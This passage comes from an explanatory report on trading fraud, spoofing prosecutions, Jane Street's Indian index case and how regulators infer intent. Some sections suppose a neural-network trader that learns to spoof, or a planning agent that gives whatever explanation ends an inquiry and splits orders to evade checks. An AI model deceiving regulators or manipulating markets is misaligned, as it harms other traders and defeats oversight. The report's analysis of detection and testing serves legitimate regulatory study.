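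Kerviel's managers also left large gaps in their supervision. His direct manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. During that time Kerviel's position grew to more than €5 billion, and in March he approved the earnings of his own main trading unit. The new manager, who had no trading experience, checked the net limit properly but did not look at the daily list of trades, which the inspectors believe would have revealed the fraud.

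The Mail & Guardian reported in 2008 that Kerviel accused the bank of negligence for failing to detect his false trades. He has also maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while it made money. The inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither the size of his positions nor how he hid them. But they found that his first manager had let him make unauthorized bets within the day, and had informally reprimanded him in 2005 over an uncovered position in Allianz shares. If Kerviel is right, the case is weaker evidence about planning agents, because even a good check achieves little when the people it alerts don't want to act. But he would have had less need to forge e-mails if everyone above him had known.

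The French banking regulator reprimanded the bank in July 2008 and fined it €4 million. The French courts convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. The country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but overturned the damages, because the lower courts had not considered the bank's own faults. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles found that those faults had contributed heavily to the loss. It held Kerviel only partly liable and ordered him to pay €1 million, the amount mentioned in Accountant.nl's *Intern rapport SocGen*.

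### The controls added afterwards

The bank introduced gross limits, checks on cancelled and modified trades, and checks on trades with late start dates. It began comparing internal trades daily instead of monthly and removing traders' write access to the middle office's systems. It also gave staff rules on when to report an alert to more senior managers. Société Générale's *Rapport du Conseil d'administration à l'Assemblée générale* (2008) put the cost at more than €100 million over two years.

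At the end of April 2008, PwC found that progress was mixed. In the equities division, the check on cancelled trades was in place, but technical problems had delayed the gross limit. The bank had not managed to introduce the check on futures deposits. It had fully removed traders' write access to only one of three systems. During a trial of biometric security, some staff left their access cards in open areas.

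Most of these controls targeted methods that Kerviel had used. The inspectors' search for other rogue traders also focused on his methods. They examined 315 employees and found nobody else using them, but they might have missed a trader who had found a different way around the checks. Mustier told Sawyer that the bank would also set up an internal fraud group of about 20 people to test whether its systems could resist fraud. Such a group could look for gaps that nobody had yet exploited, as long as its members planned as carefully as Kerviel had.

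## Spoofing: orders that are unlawful only because of the intent behind them

A spoofer's orders are real, unlike Kerviel's fictitious trades, which one phone call to the supposed counterparty was enough to disprove. The exchange accepts the orders, and anyone who trades against one before the spoofer cancels it gets a valid trade. Under US law, such an order is spoofing only if the trader intended from the start to cancel it before it traded, so an honest trader can legally place and cancel an identical order.

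### How an order that never trades can move a price

An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of the orders waiting to trade. Someone who wants to buy at once pays the lowest price any seller in the book will accept, and someone who wants to sell at once gets the highest price any buyer has bid. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued a London trader, Navinder Sarao. According to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange can see the total quantity at each of the ten best prices on either side of the book, but usually can't tell individual orders apart. Many of them compare the two sides. If there is far more for sale than buyers want, they expect the price to fall and trade accordingly, and many programs do this automatically.

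Suppose a trader owns 500 shares of a stock, and other people's orders are as follows.

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $50.03 | 1,500 | |
| $50.02 | 1,200 | |
| $50.01 | 900 | |
| $50.00 | | 1,000 |
| $49.99 | | 1,200 |
| $49.98 | | 1,400 |

The trader could sell immediately at $50.00 but wants $50.01, so the trader offers the 500 shares at that price, behind the 900 already there. The trader then bids for 9,000 shares at $49.99 and 8,000 at $49.98. The book now shows 20,600 shares wanted and only 4,100 for sale. Programs that predict a price rise quickly buy at $50.01, and once they have bought 1,400 shares there, the trader's 500 have been sold. The trader then cancels both bids. The bids were unlikely to be filled, because sellers would first have had to fill the orders for 1,000 shares at $50.00.

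The trick earned an extra $5. The trader can do the same thing in reverse to buy the shares back cheaply, and a program can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

The broker imagined earlier would not block any of this. It rejects prices more than 5 percent from the current quote, orders above 25,000 shares and any third identical order within a second. Both bids are within 0.1 percent of the market price, the larger is for 9,000 shares, and no two orders are the same. Together the bids are worth about $850,000, well within a $10 million credit limit. The credit limit caps how much false demand the trader can display at once, because open orders count towards it, and the position limit that no agent can exceed would do the same. But a cap low enough to make the false bids unconvincing would also block anyone who really wanted to buy 17,000 shares.

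Looking for cancelled orders does not help much either. A firm that stands ready to buy at $50.00 and sell at $50.01 has to replace both orders whenever the price moves, so it may cancel nearly all the orders it sends. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) reports that Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing, argued in his appeal brief that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. The court neither adopted nor rejected that figure.

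### The offence in section 747

Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, has prohibited spoofing in futures trading since July 2011. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering with "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The offence does not require proof that the price moved.

The section, quoted in full in CFTC guidance (2013), also bans trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close. Congress therefore included recklessness in that clause but did not mention it in the next, which covers spoofing. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a law firm's guide, explains that even in a civil case the CFTC must show some degree of intent beyond recklessness.

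Another law firm, Milbank (2015), pointed out that the definition could cover ordinary practices. For example, a trader who owns a stock may place a stop-loss order, which sells the stock if its price falls to a set level, while hoping to cancel the order before it executes. Milbank also raised the argument that any order genuinely exposed to the market is legitimate because someone might accept it.

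In Coscia's case, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished stop-loss orders from spoofing. It reasoned that a trader who places a stop-loss order wants it to trade if a certain event happens, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. The distinction makes sense, but the same order can be lawful or spoofing depending on the trader's intent, so a court has to find out what the trader would have wanted in circumstances that may never have arisen.

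### United States v. Coscia

Coscia was the first trader convicted under the provision, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that his appeal produced the first guidance on it from a federal appeals court. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he used two programs written to his specifications.

The court describes one round of trading in copper. The program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, which was above the market, and then placed large bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. The rising bids suggested strong demand, and the five contracts sold. The program then bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and offered a total of 184 at $3.2770 and $3.2765. The small bid traded almost immediately, and the program cancelled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The program gained 0.05 cents a pound on five contracts of 25,000 pounds each, or $62.50. Coscia's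 programs did this tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning $1.4 million.

The trial evidence compared his large orders with his own small ones and with other people's.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
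| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia's average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64. During the two months he used the software on the Intercontinental Exchange, he accounted for 96 percent of all cancellations in its Brent oil futures.

The comparison between Coscia's large and small orders is the most damaging evidence, because it undercuts the defense that everyone cancels orders. A compliance director at the exchange testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes, and his small orders were about 100 times more likely to trade than his large ones.

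These figures prove that Coscia cancelled his orders, but the jury had to decide what he intended when he placed them. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as one was partly filled, or once the small orders had traded completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why the programs cancelled only the large orders this way, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said it reduced his risk.

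Coscia's lawyers argued that the orders were real and that other traders could and did trade against them. The court replied that he had confused illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. It upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence.

The court listed six pieces of evidence of intent, four from trading records and two from Park, and said that no single piece necessarily established spoofing. The records alone might well have persuaded a jury, since it is hard to think of an honest strategy that would produce them. Park's evidence was most useful for showing how the program responded when a large order began to trade. Fewer than one in a thousand of Coscia's large orders in Chicago were filled, so the records contained relatively few examples of that response, but the program's design contained the rule for it.

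### Limits on the ratio of orders to trades

The EU's 2014 directive on financial markets required trading venues to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. Such a limit is a reasonable way to protect an exchange's computers from a flood of messages, but Coscia's figures suggest that it would be a poor test for spoofing.

Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones on the Intercontinental Exchange. At the fill rates given in court, about 3,650 of these 31,596 orders traded, or roughly one in nine. If honest high-frequency traders really cancel 98 percent of their orders, only one in 50 of those orders trades. A limit of 20 orders per trade would then have stopped them but not Coscia.

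Measuring quantity instead of the number of orders would help, because his large orders would count for more. But if every large order was for 50 contracts and every small one for 5, about 2 percent of the quantity he ordered traded, which would only make him look like other traders. A spoofer too close to a limit could also add small, harmless trades.

The difference between Coscia's two order sizes would have exposed him, but a planning agent could easily remove it by splitting each false order into several the size of its real ones. Other traders see only the total at each price, so ten bids for 5 contracts look the same to them as one bid for 50.

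### Navinder Sarao

Sarao worried about being noticed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), in which he admitted the CFTC's allegations, quotes his e-mails to programmers. In early 2009 he wrote of "moving the market" and of wanting to "spoof" it down. He asked for an easy way to vary his order sizes, because people would catch on if he kept using the same ones, "rendering my spoofing pointless". Three days later he complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that other people were trading against them.

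One of the resulting programs placed four to six very large sell orders for S&P 500 futures, usually at least three price steps above the lowest offer. When the market price changed, the program moved all the orders within about half a second to keep them from being filled. Together they averaged about 2,000 contracts, worth $129 million. Sarao switched the program on 3,653 times and placed 19,888 orders with it, of which only 90 were even partly filled. The price fell by a little more than one step on average while the program ran, and each contract he actually traded was at least 1.7 times as profitable as when he had no false orders in the book.

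Another program let Sarao put orders closer to the market price, where they looked more convincing. The exchange filled orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, and moved an order to the back of the queue if its owner increased its size. Whenever enough new orders arrived behind one of Sarao's, the program added one contract to his, which moved it to the back again.

Here the outputs alone are strong evidence of intent. A trader who wants an order filled has no reason to keep giving up its place in the queue, and the exchange had a record of every change. Surveillance staff who knew to search for repeated one-contract increases could have found Sarao without reading his e-mails. The first program would have been harder to identify as spoofing, because honest traders also move their orders when the price moves.

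According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao traded through four brokers between 2010 and 2014, mostly one after another, so each broker had only part of his record.

On 6 May 2010, the day of the crash in US share prices, he ran the first program for more than two hours, until 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. By the end, its six orders totalled almost as much as all the buy orders in the visible book. The steepest fall began a minute after he switched it off. The court found that his actions contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, a weaker finding than that he caused the crash.

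The ban on spoofing was not yet in force in May 2010, so for that period the court relied on the older offence of manipulation. It found that Sarao could influence the price, intended to do so and caused artificial prices. After July 2011, tens of thousands of orders he meant to cancel were enough to establish spoofing, whatever their effect on the price. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of twice that amount. Because he settled, no court had to decide whether his trading records alone proved his intent.

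### JPMorgan's traders

Much of the evidence of intent at JPMorgan came from conversations. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2020) finds that traders on the bank's precious metals and US Treasuries desks, including the heads of both, placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders between 2008 and 2016. In February 2009, a trader told a salesperson in a chat that a colleague was "bidding up on the futures trying to get some off", and the salesperson soon replied, "that worked!"

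Comparing order sizes would not have caught one of the CFTC's examples. On 3 March 2014, the head of the precious metals desk offered five gold contracts at $1,348.20 an ounce. About a second later he began placing six bids just below that price, for 30 contracts in all, so each bid was about as large as the order he wanted to fill. His five contracts sold as soon as the sixth bid was in place, and within three-quarters of a second he began cancelling the bids. An analyst can see the pattern only by comparing the timing of orders on both sides of the market, and even then a single instance could be an honest change of mind, though hundreds of thousands of them could not.

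Some of the traders had another motive that did not show in their orders. JPMorgan held options that would pay out, or cost it money, if a metal reached a certain price, and traders sometimes placed futures orders to push the price towards or away from that level. To recognize this motive from outputs, an overseer would need the bank's option positions as well as its orders.

JPMorgan's monitoring could not identify spoofing effectively before 2014. The bank then adopted a better tool, which produced alerts. The exchange and the CFTC made inquiries, and one of the bank's traders made allegations internally. Spoofing still continued into 2016, and the CFTC found that JPMorgan had failed to supervise its staff. As with Kerviel, the people who received the warnings did not stop the trading.

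The CFTC (2020) put the total settlement at $920.2 million, a record for the agency. It consisted of $311.7 million for other traders' losses, $172.0 million of the bank's gains and a $436.4 million penalty. JPMorgan settled without admitting or denying the findings, except for what it admitted in related cases.

The CFTC (2024) later found a gap that the settlement had not revealed. Between 2014 and 2021, JPMorgan had failed to load billions of order messages from one exchange into its surveillance systems, so no method of detecting spoofing could have found anything in them. Most of the messages came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access. The bank had not checked whether the data were complete, because it assumed that a feed directly from an exchange needed no testing.

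### The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar

Evidence of design was less useful against the programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, built Sarao a program with a function for keeping orders at the back of the queue. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, prosecutors charged him in 2018 with conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing.

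The main question at Thakkar's trial was whether he knew what Sarao would do with the software, according to *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie. Sarao made more than $1 million from spoofing with it but had paid Edge only $24,200. Thakkar argued that a programmer should not be criminally responsible for a customer's trading. He also claimed, according to an earlier Perkins Coie article, that he had never met Sarao in person and that Sarao had spoken only of keeping orders at the back of the book.

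The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other counts, and ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the government then decided not to retry him.

The CFTC also sued, but in August 2020 it agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself, while his company, Edge, agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). In sharp contrast to the criminal trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) finds that Edge knew its customer planned to spoof. It cites e-mails, calls, online meetings and a written specification stating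 that the customer "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. The function also cancelled an order as soon as any part of it traded.

Edge neither admitted nor denied this, and an agreed finding is weaker evidence than a verdict. Still, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the specification. It shows most clearly that the customer didn't want the orders to trade. Concluding that the programmer understood why requires a further inference, and prosecutors could not persuade a jury of it beyond reasonable doubt. In Coscia's case they had avoided the problem by calling the programmer as a witness instead of charging him.

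### Cases in 2025

Recent American cases have been smaller. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025) describes a settlement with Brett Falloon and Flatiron Futures Traders over spoofing in share index futures in 2022. Falloon also received a 12-month trading ban.

In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop its case against the energy trading firm Logista Advisors and its chief executive, with no right to bring it again. The agency had alleged a continuous pattern of spoofing across hundreds of trades in early 2020, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*. A week after the dismissal, a court entered agreed judgments against two former JPMorgan metals traders, Michael Nowak and Gregg Smith. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes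 to an end* reports that Smith must pay $200,000. An agency can drop or settle a case for many reasons, so the Logista dismissal is not good evidence that the firm's trading records were insufficient to prove intent.

### The European test

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation classes an order as manipulation, regardless of the trader's intent, if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. The article also explicitly covers algorithmic strategies and lists effects such as making it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

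An exception applies if a person can establish legitimate reasons for the order and show that it conformed with an accepted market practice. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines an accepted market practice as a specific practice that a national authority has accepted under a formal procedure, so one that traders merely consider normal does not qualify. A companion regulation (Government of Gibraltar version) lists examples of manipulation and adds that some may be legitimate if the trader can meet both conditions.

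This exception makes intent relevant again, because it depends partly on the trader's reasons. But it reverses the burden of proof. An American prosecutor has to prove that the trader's purpose was bad, while a European trader who relies on the exception has to prove both that the purpose was good and that the authorities have accepted the practice.

Intent also comes in earlier, and probably matters more there. In the example of the 500 shares, the bid for 9,000 signalled that somebody wanted 9,000 shares. Whether that signal was true depends on whether the trader did want them, not on how much it moved the price. The order and the market's reaction could be identical in either case, so a regulator can't decide whether the signal was false without some view of what the trader wanted. Deciding which orders are "genuine" requires the same kind of view. The artificial-price part of the test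 depends less on intent, but it requires someone to say what the price should have been.

The European test still makes enforcement easier. A regulator can infer from a record like Coscia's that the signals were misleading, without calling the programmer to testify or finding an e-mail about decoys. The EU still requires intent for the most serious penalties. Its directive on criminal sanctions requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

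### Programs that nobody told to spoof

Coscia and Sarao asked for programs that would mislead the market, so a court could find the intent in their requests. Suppose instead that a firm trains a neural network to trade for profit, and the network learns, as experimental programs have, that false orders are profitable. Nobody at the firm has written an e-mail about decoys or a line of code specifying when to cancel, and the firm can truthfully say that it only wanted to make money.

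A spoofing program differs from an honest one in how it would respond if its order were about to trade, and in whether it would have placed the order if nobody could see it. Showing that the network was likely to cancel an order when it placed it is not enough, because if Coscia's 98 percent figure is right, the same is true of most honest high-frequency programs.

If the trader is a program, an investigator can test both. The investigator restores a saved copy to the moment before the order and changes the market so that another trader starts to accept the order. An honest program would generally complete the trade, while a spoofing program would try to withdraw. The investigator then hides the order from the other simulated traders. If the program no longer places it, its purpose was to be seen by other traders. A prosecutor can't run these tests on a human trader. The tests don't require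 understanding the network's internal workings, but they do require access to the program, an exact record of its state and a simulation of other traders that the program can't distinguish from the real market.

Legal scholars have proposed changing the law instead. One option is to judge programs by their effects, much as Article 12 does, which avoids having to decide whether a network can intend anything. But effects can be hard to prove. Averaged over thousands of uses, Sarao's first program moved the price by little more than one step, and in any single use a move that small could easily have been chance. Honest large orders also move prices, so the test would need some way other than intent to excuse them.

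Another proposal is to hold the firm that deploys a program liable for what the program does. American law already has the beginnings of this. The CFTC's finding that JPMorgan failed to supervise its traders did not require that any supervisor intended to spoof, and a similar duty could require firms to test their programs for manipulation and monitor them in use. If firms were liable even when they had taken every reasonable precaution, they would have the strongest incentive to find manipulation, but some would pay for harm they could not have foreseen. If they were liable only for carelessness, courts would have to decide how much testing is enough. Thakkar's case also raises the question of who should pay when one company builds a program and another trades with it.

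Regulators could also require firms to explain why their programs place particular orders. Park could explain Coscia's software because the conditions for cancelling were written into it. A neural network has no such written conditions, and a later explanation may not describe how it chose. If the network is a planning agent, it may produce whatever explanation ends the inquiry, as Kerviel did. A regulator would therefore need to check the explanation against the program's behaviour. If a firm said that its network had placed a large bid to buy the shares, the regulator could run a copy, offer it the shares and see whether it bought them.

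## Jane Street in India: whether a pattern of permitted trades was manipulation

Cancelled orders help to expose spoofers, but India's case against Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, concerns completed trades. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleged that the firm had moved a share index to profit from much larger bets on that index. SEBI impounded Rs 48.4 billion, or about $570 million according to Fortune (2025), its estimate of the unlawful gains. SEBI accepts that trading shares, futures and options at the same time breaks no rule. Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is expensive.

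SEBI's findings are provisional because it issued the order before finishing its investigation or giving the firm a hearing. The order's text is in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular to the exchange's members.

### Index options on the day they expire

The main index in the case, Bank Nifty, tracks 12 Indian bank stocks. A call option on the index pays the amount by which it settles above a set level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it settles below the strike. If the strike is 47,000 and the index settles at 46,064, the put pays 936 rupees and the call pays nothing. The settlement level is based on the stocks' average prices over the last 30 minutes of trading.

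Traders compare options with shares by their cash-equivalent exposure, or delta, which is the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options from a small move in the index. Options provide a lot of exposure for little money. In SEBI's example, one rupee of options bought a day before expiry carries the same exposure as a share worth 100 rupees.

By this measure, trading in Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024 was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 stocks. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded all three of the largest stocks. A purchase big enough to move the stocks therefore affects the price of a far larger quantity of options, and most of those trading the options never see it.

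### One day's trades

SEBI analysed 17 January in the most detail because it was Jane Street's most profitable day in these options. The index opened 3.2 percent down after HDFC Bank reported disappointing results.

| | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures on them | Bought Rs 43.7 billion | Sold Rs 53.7 billion |
| Bet on a fall, through options | Grew from Rs 73.1 billion to Rs 394.3 billion | Peaked at Rs 466.2 billion at about 13:53 |

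Jane Street accounted for between 15 and 25 percent of morning trading in nearly all the stocks. SEBI alleges that the firm's morning purchases held the index up, which made calls expensive and puts cheap. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at those prices. It then sold the shares and futures aggressively, which pushed the index down and made its options position more valuable. The index closed at 46,064. Jane Street lost Rs 0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made Rs 7.35 billion on the options.

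In the morning, Jane Street used options to add Rs 321 billion to its bet that the index would fall, 7.3 times the value of the shares and futures it bought. If the index fell by 1 percent, the added options would gain about Rs 3.2 billion and the shares and futures would lose about Rs 0.44 billion.

### Whether the options were mispriced

Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that its share trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement, but the option prices in SEBI's order give some support to Jane Street's arbitrage defence.

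Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike *K* produces the same gain or loss as owning the index. With only hours to expiry, interest hardly matters, so if the call costs *C* and the put costs *P*, the options imply an index level of *K* + *C* − *P*. At the end of the first minute of trading, the 47,000 call cost 479.90 and the put cost 144.90, which implied a level of 47,335 when the index was at 46,814.

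| End of minute | Index | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The other nine strikes in SEBI's table give almost the same level for the first minute, so the gap is unlikely to come from one odd price. An arbitrageur who noticed the gap would have bought the shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did, and that trading would have closed it. The 47,000 call became cheaper over these minutes even though the index rose 363 points, which fits poorly with SEBI's claim that the purchases made calls expensive. SEBI could reply that call prices would have fallen further without the purchases.

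Mispricing explains the direction of the early trades much better than their size. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought Rs 5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six largest banks and added Rs 87.5 billion to its bet on a fall. A pure arbitrageur would keep the two sides roughly equal. Jane Street could fairly say that it was already a large share of the market and could not buy enough stock to match the bet, but an arbitrageur in that position would normally sell fewer options. Jane Street also kept adding to the bet for more than two hours after the price gap had nearly closed, although the gap may have reopened later.

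The unequal sizes are therefore evidence against pure arbitrage, but they don't prove manipulation. A trader who expected bank shares to keep falling could lawfully have held the same options, and could have bought some shares to reduce the risk.

### The afternoon sales

The afternoon is harder to explain as hedging. A trader who holds shares against expiring options would usually sell them in the last 30 minutes, at the prices that determine the settlement. Jane Street began selling at 11:49, and its bet on a fall kept growing for another two hours. Such a bet can grow without any new trades, because an option's exposure changes with the index. But selling shares also added to the bet, whereas a trader removing unwanted exposure would have reduced it.

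SEBI also emphasizes that Jane Street lost money on the shares, and argues that these trades made no economic sense on their own. Over the 15 days on which SEBI alleges this pattern, Jane Street lost Rs 2.0 billion on shares and futures and made Rs 39.1 billion on Bank Nifty options. The losses alone are weak evidence of motive, because a genuine hedge also loses money when the position it protects makes money.

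Jane Street traded four or five times as much in the stocks and futures on the day the options expired as on the days before and after. This is weak evidence of manipulation for the same reason, since someone arbitraging the expiring options would also trade most that day.

### Measuring pressure on the price

SEBI compared each trade with the one before it to show that Jane Street pushed prices. If the firm bought a share for 5 paise more than the last price, SEBI credited it with a rise of 5 paise. For the morning's share purchases, these rises add up to 49,048 index points, while everyone else's trades add up to a fall of 49,194 points. The index itself was about 47,000, so Jane Street cannot have moved it by 49,048 points.

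Suppose buyers pay 100.05 rupees for a share and sellers receive 100.00. If one firm buys a thousand times and somebody else sells after each purchase, SEBI's method would attribute a 50-rupee rise to the firm, although the price never left that range. The method shows that Jane Street often paid the sellers' price instead of waiting, but an impatient arbitrageur would do that too.

SEBI alleges a second pattern, which it calls "extended marking the close", on 10 July 2024 and two other Bank Nifty expiry days. In the last hour on 10 July, Jane Street sold Rs 28 billion of shares and futures while holding options that would gain from a fall. Its sales made up more than 35 percent of trading in each bank's stock futures. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes. But its own tables show that the index future and eight of the eleven banks' futures were priced higher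 at the end of Jane Street's selling than at the start. Prices might have risen more without the sales, but SEBI would need to estimate how much more to know how much Jane Street gained from them.

SEBI ranked days by Jane Street's profit from Bank Nifty options and took the top 30. Of the 19 expiry days among them, it selected 17 after studying the trades minute by minute, then added one from an earlier review. On any trader's most profitable days, prices will have moved in the trader's favour. A fairer test would include every expiry day on which Jane Street traded in the same way, whether it made or lost money.

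*An Analysis of SEBI's Jane Street Order (Part 1)*, by TradingHub, which sells surveillance software, finds that 17 January was not typical. On 12 of the 20 days it examined, Jane Street had mainly sold calls and puts together, a bet that the index would stay near a certain level. The index moved in the firm's favour on all 12, but SEBI had selected these days too. TradingHub also found that changes in Jane Street's option exposure predicted the index over the next few minutes better than its share and futures trades did. That weakens SEBI's account of how the firm moved the index, though large option trades could also be used to manipulate it.

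### Limits, and the exchange's warning

SEBI accuses Jane Street of breaking anti-fraud rules, not of exceeding a position limit. The exchange observed that the firm had "abnormally high delta positions" but a small net position when measured by open interest, which counts contracts, according to TaxTMI (2025), a legal database with extracts from the order.

In the first eight minutes of 17 January, Jane Street bought 3.5 million calls and sold 2.4 million, and it sold 3.1 million puts and bought 2.6 million. These trades were a bet on a rise by number of options, but an Rs 87.5 billion bet on a fall by cash-equivalent exposure, because many of the calls it bought had strikes so far above the index that their prices barely moved with it. If a limit simply counted options, a planning agent could satisfy it by adding cheap options of this kind.

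India also bars foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day. Jane Street's foreign companies held large positions in futures and options, while its Indian subsidiary, which the rule didn't cover, did the day trading in shares. SEBI concluded that this arrangement let the group get around the prohibition without breaking it.

On 6 February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid large cash-equivalent positions and certain patterns of trading. The firm replied twice that month and, according to SEBI, made commitments to the exchange. On 15 May its options on another index, Nifty, went from a bet of Rs 171 billion on a fall to a bet of Rs 383 billion on a rise. During the period when it was also buying Nifty futures, it bought about a quarter of all those traded. SEBI alleges that Jane Street was marking the close again that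 day and on two others in May.

Whether those trades were manipulative is as disputed as it is for the earlier ones, but their size is not hard to measure. An automatic limit on cash-equivalent exposure could have stopped the position from growing without anyone having to judge its purpose. Since October 2025, SEBI has capped each trader's net intraday position in index options at Rs 50 billion in cash-equivalent terms, about an eighth of Jane Street's bet at 11:47 on 17 January. The cap also restricts honest traders who want to sell a lot of overpriced options and hedge them with shares.

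According to TradingHub, exchanges now monitor exposure in real time, and surveillance checks whether a trader with large option positions is also trading aggressively in shares. Manipulation across linked markets can still happen on a smaller scale. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian firms, alleging that they used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on less liquid stocks. A cap on index options would not prevent this, because it would not cover options on individual stocks.

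### What could show the purpose of the trades

Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation* reports that Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, suggested imagining the same strategy with every trade a hundred times smaller. Let *V* be the size of the option bet, *g* the profit per rupee from mispricing, *S* the value of shares traded, and *k* the fractional change in the index caused by each rupee of shares traded. Arbitrage earns *gV*. Moving the index earns *kSV*, because the gain depends on both the size of the move and the size of the bet. When every trade shrinks a hundredfold, the arbitrage profit falls to a hundredth and the profit from moving the index falls to a ten-thousandth. A strategy that still earned as much per rupee bet would therefore be arbitrage, since one that relied on moving the index would earn only a hundredth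 as much per rupee.

Nobody can repeat the trades of 17 January at a hundredth of the size, and estimating *k* from the trades is difficult. Jane Street may have its own estimates, since trading firms routinely forecast how far their orders will move prices and normally treat that movement as a cost. Internal documents showing that the firm counted it as a gain on its options would strongly support SEBI. Documents showing that the firm expected the same profit from mispricing alone would support the defence, especially if they were written before the investigation.

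SEBI inferred the purpose of Jane Street's trades mainly from the trades themselves. But it first examined the firm in April 2024 because of press reports about the firm's lawsuit over the alleged theft of a secret strategy for trading Indian options, not because of a surveillance alert.

### The appeal

The order barred Jane Street from trading in India until it paid the Rs 48.4 billion into an escrow account. Jane Street paid on 14 July 2025 while reserving its right to challenge the order, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A week later, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the ban had lapsed, but the direction not to engage in manipulation remained.

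In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal and accused SEBI of bias. It later told the tribunal that earlier surveillance reports from the exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If so, officials who examined the firm's trades reached opposite conclusions, although the later investigation was more detailed.

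By October 2026, the two sides were arguing over Jane Street's request for order logs and details of who had traded with it. The logs could help establish whether the option or share trades came first, which minute-by-minute totals can't show. SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). SEBI argued that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading instead, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

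On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

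## Regulation AT: the US proposal to let a regulator read trading code

In 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed to look at the programs behind firms' trades, whereas SEBI judged Jane Street mainly by the trades themselves. Trading firms would have had to keep their programs' source code, with a record of every material change, and let the agency read it without a subpoena. The CFTC never adopted this requirement, and it withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

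### The proposal of 2015

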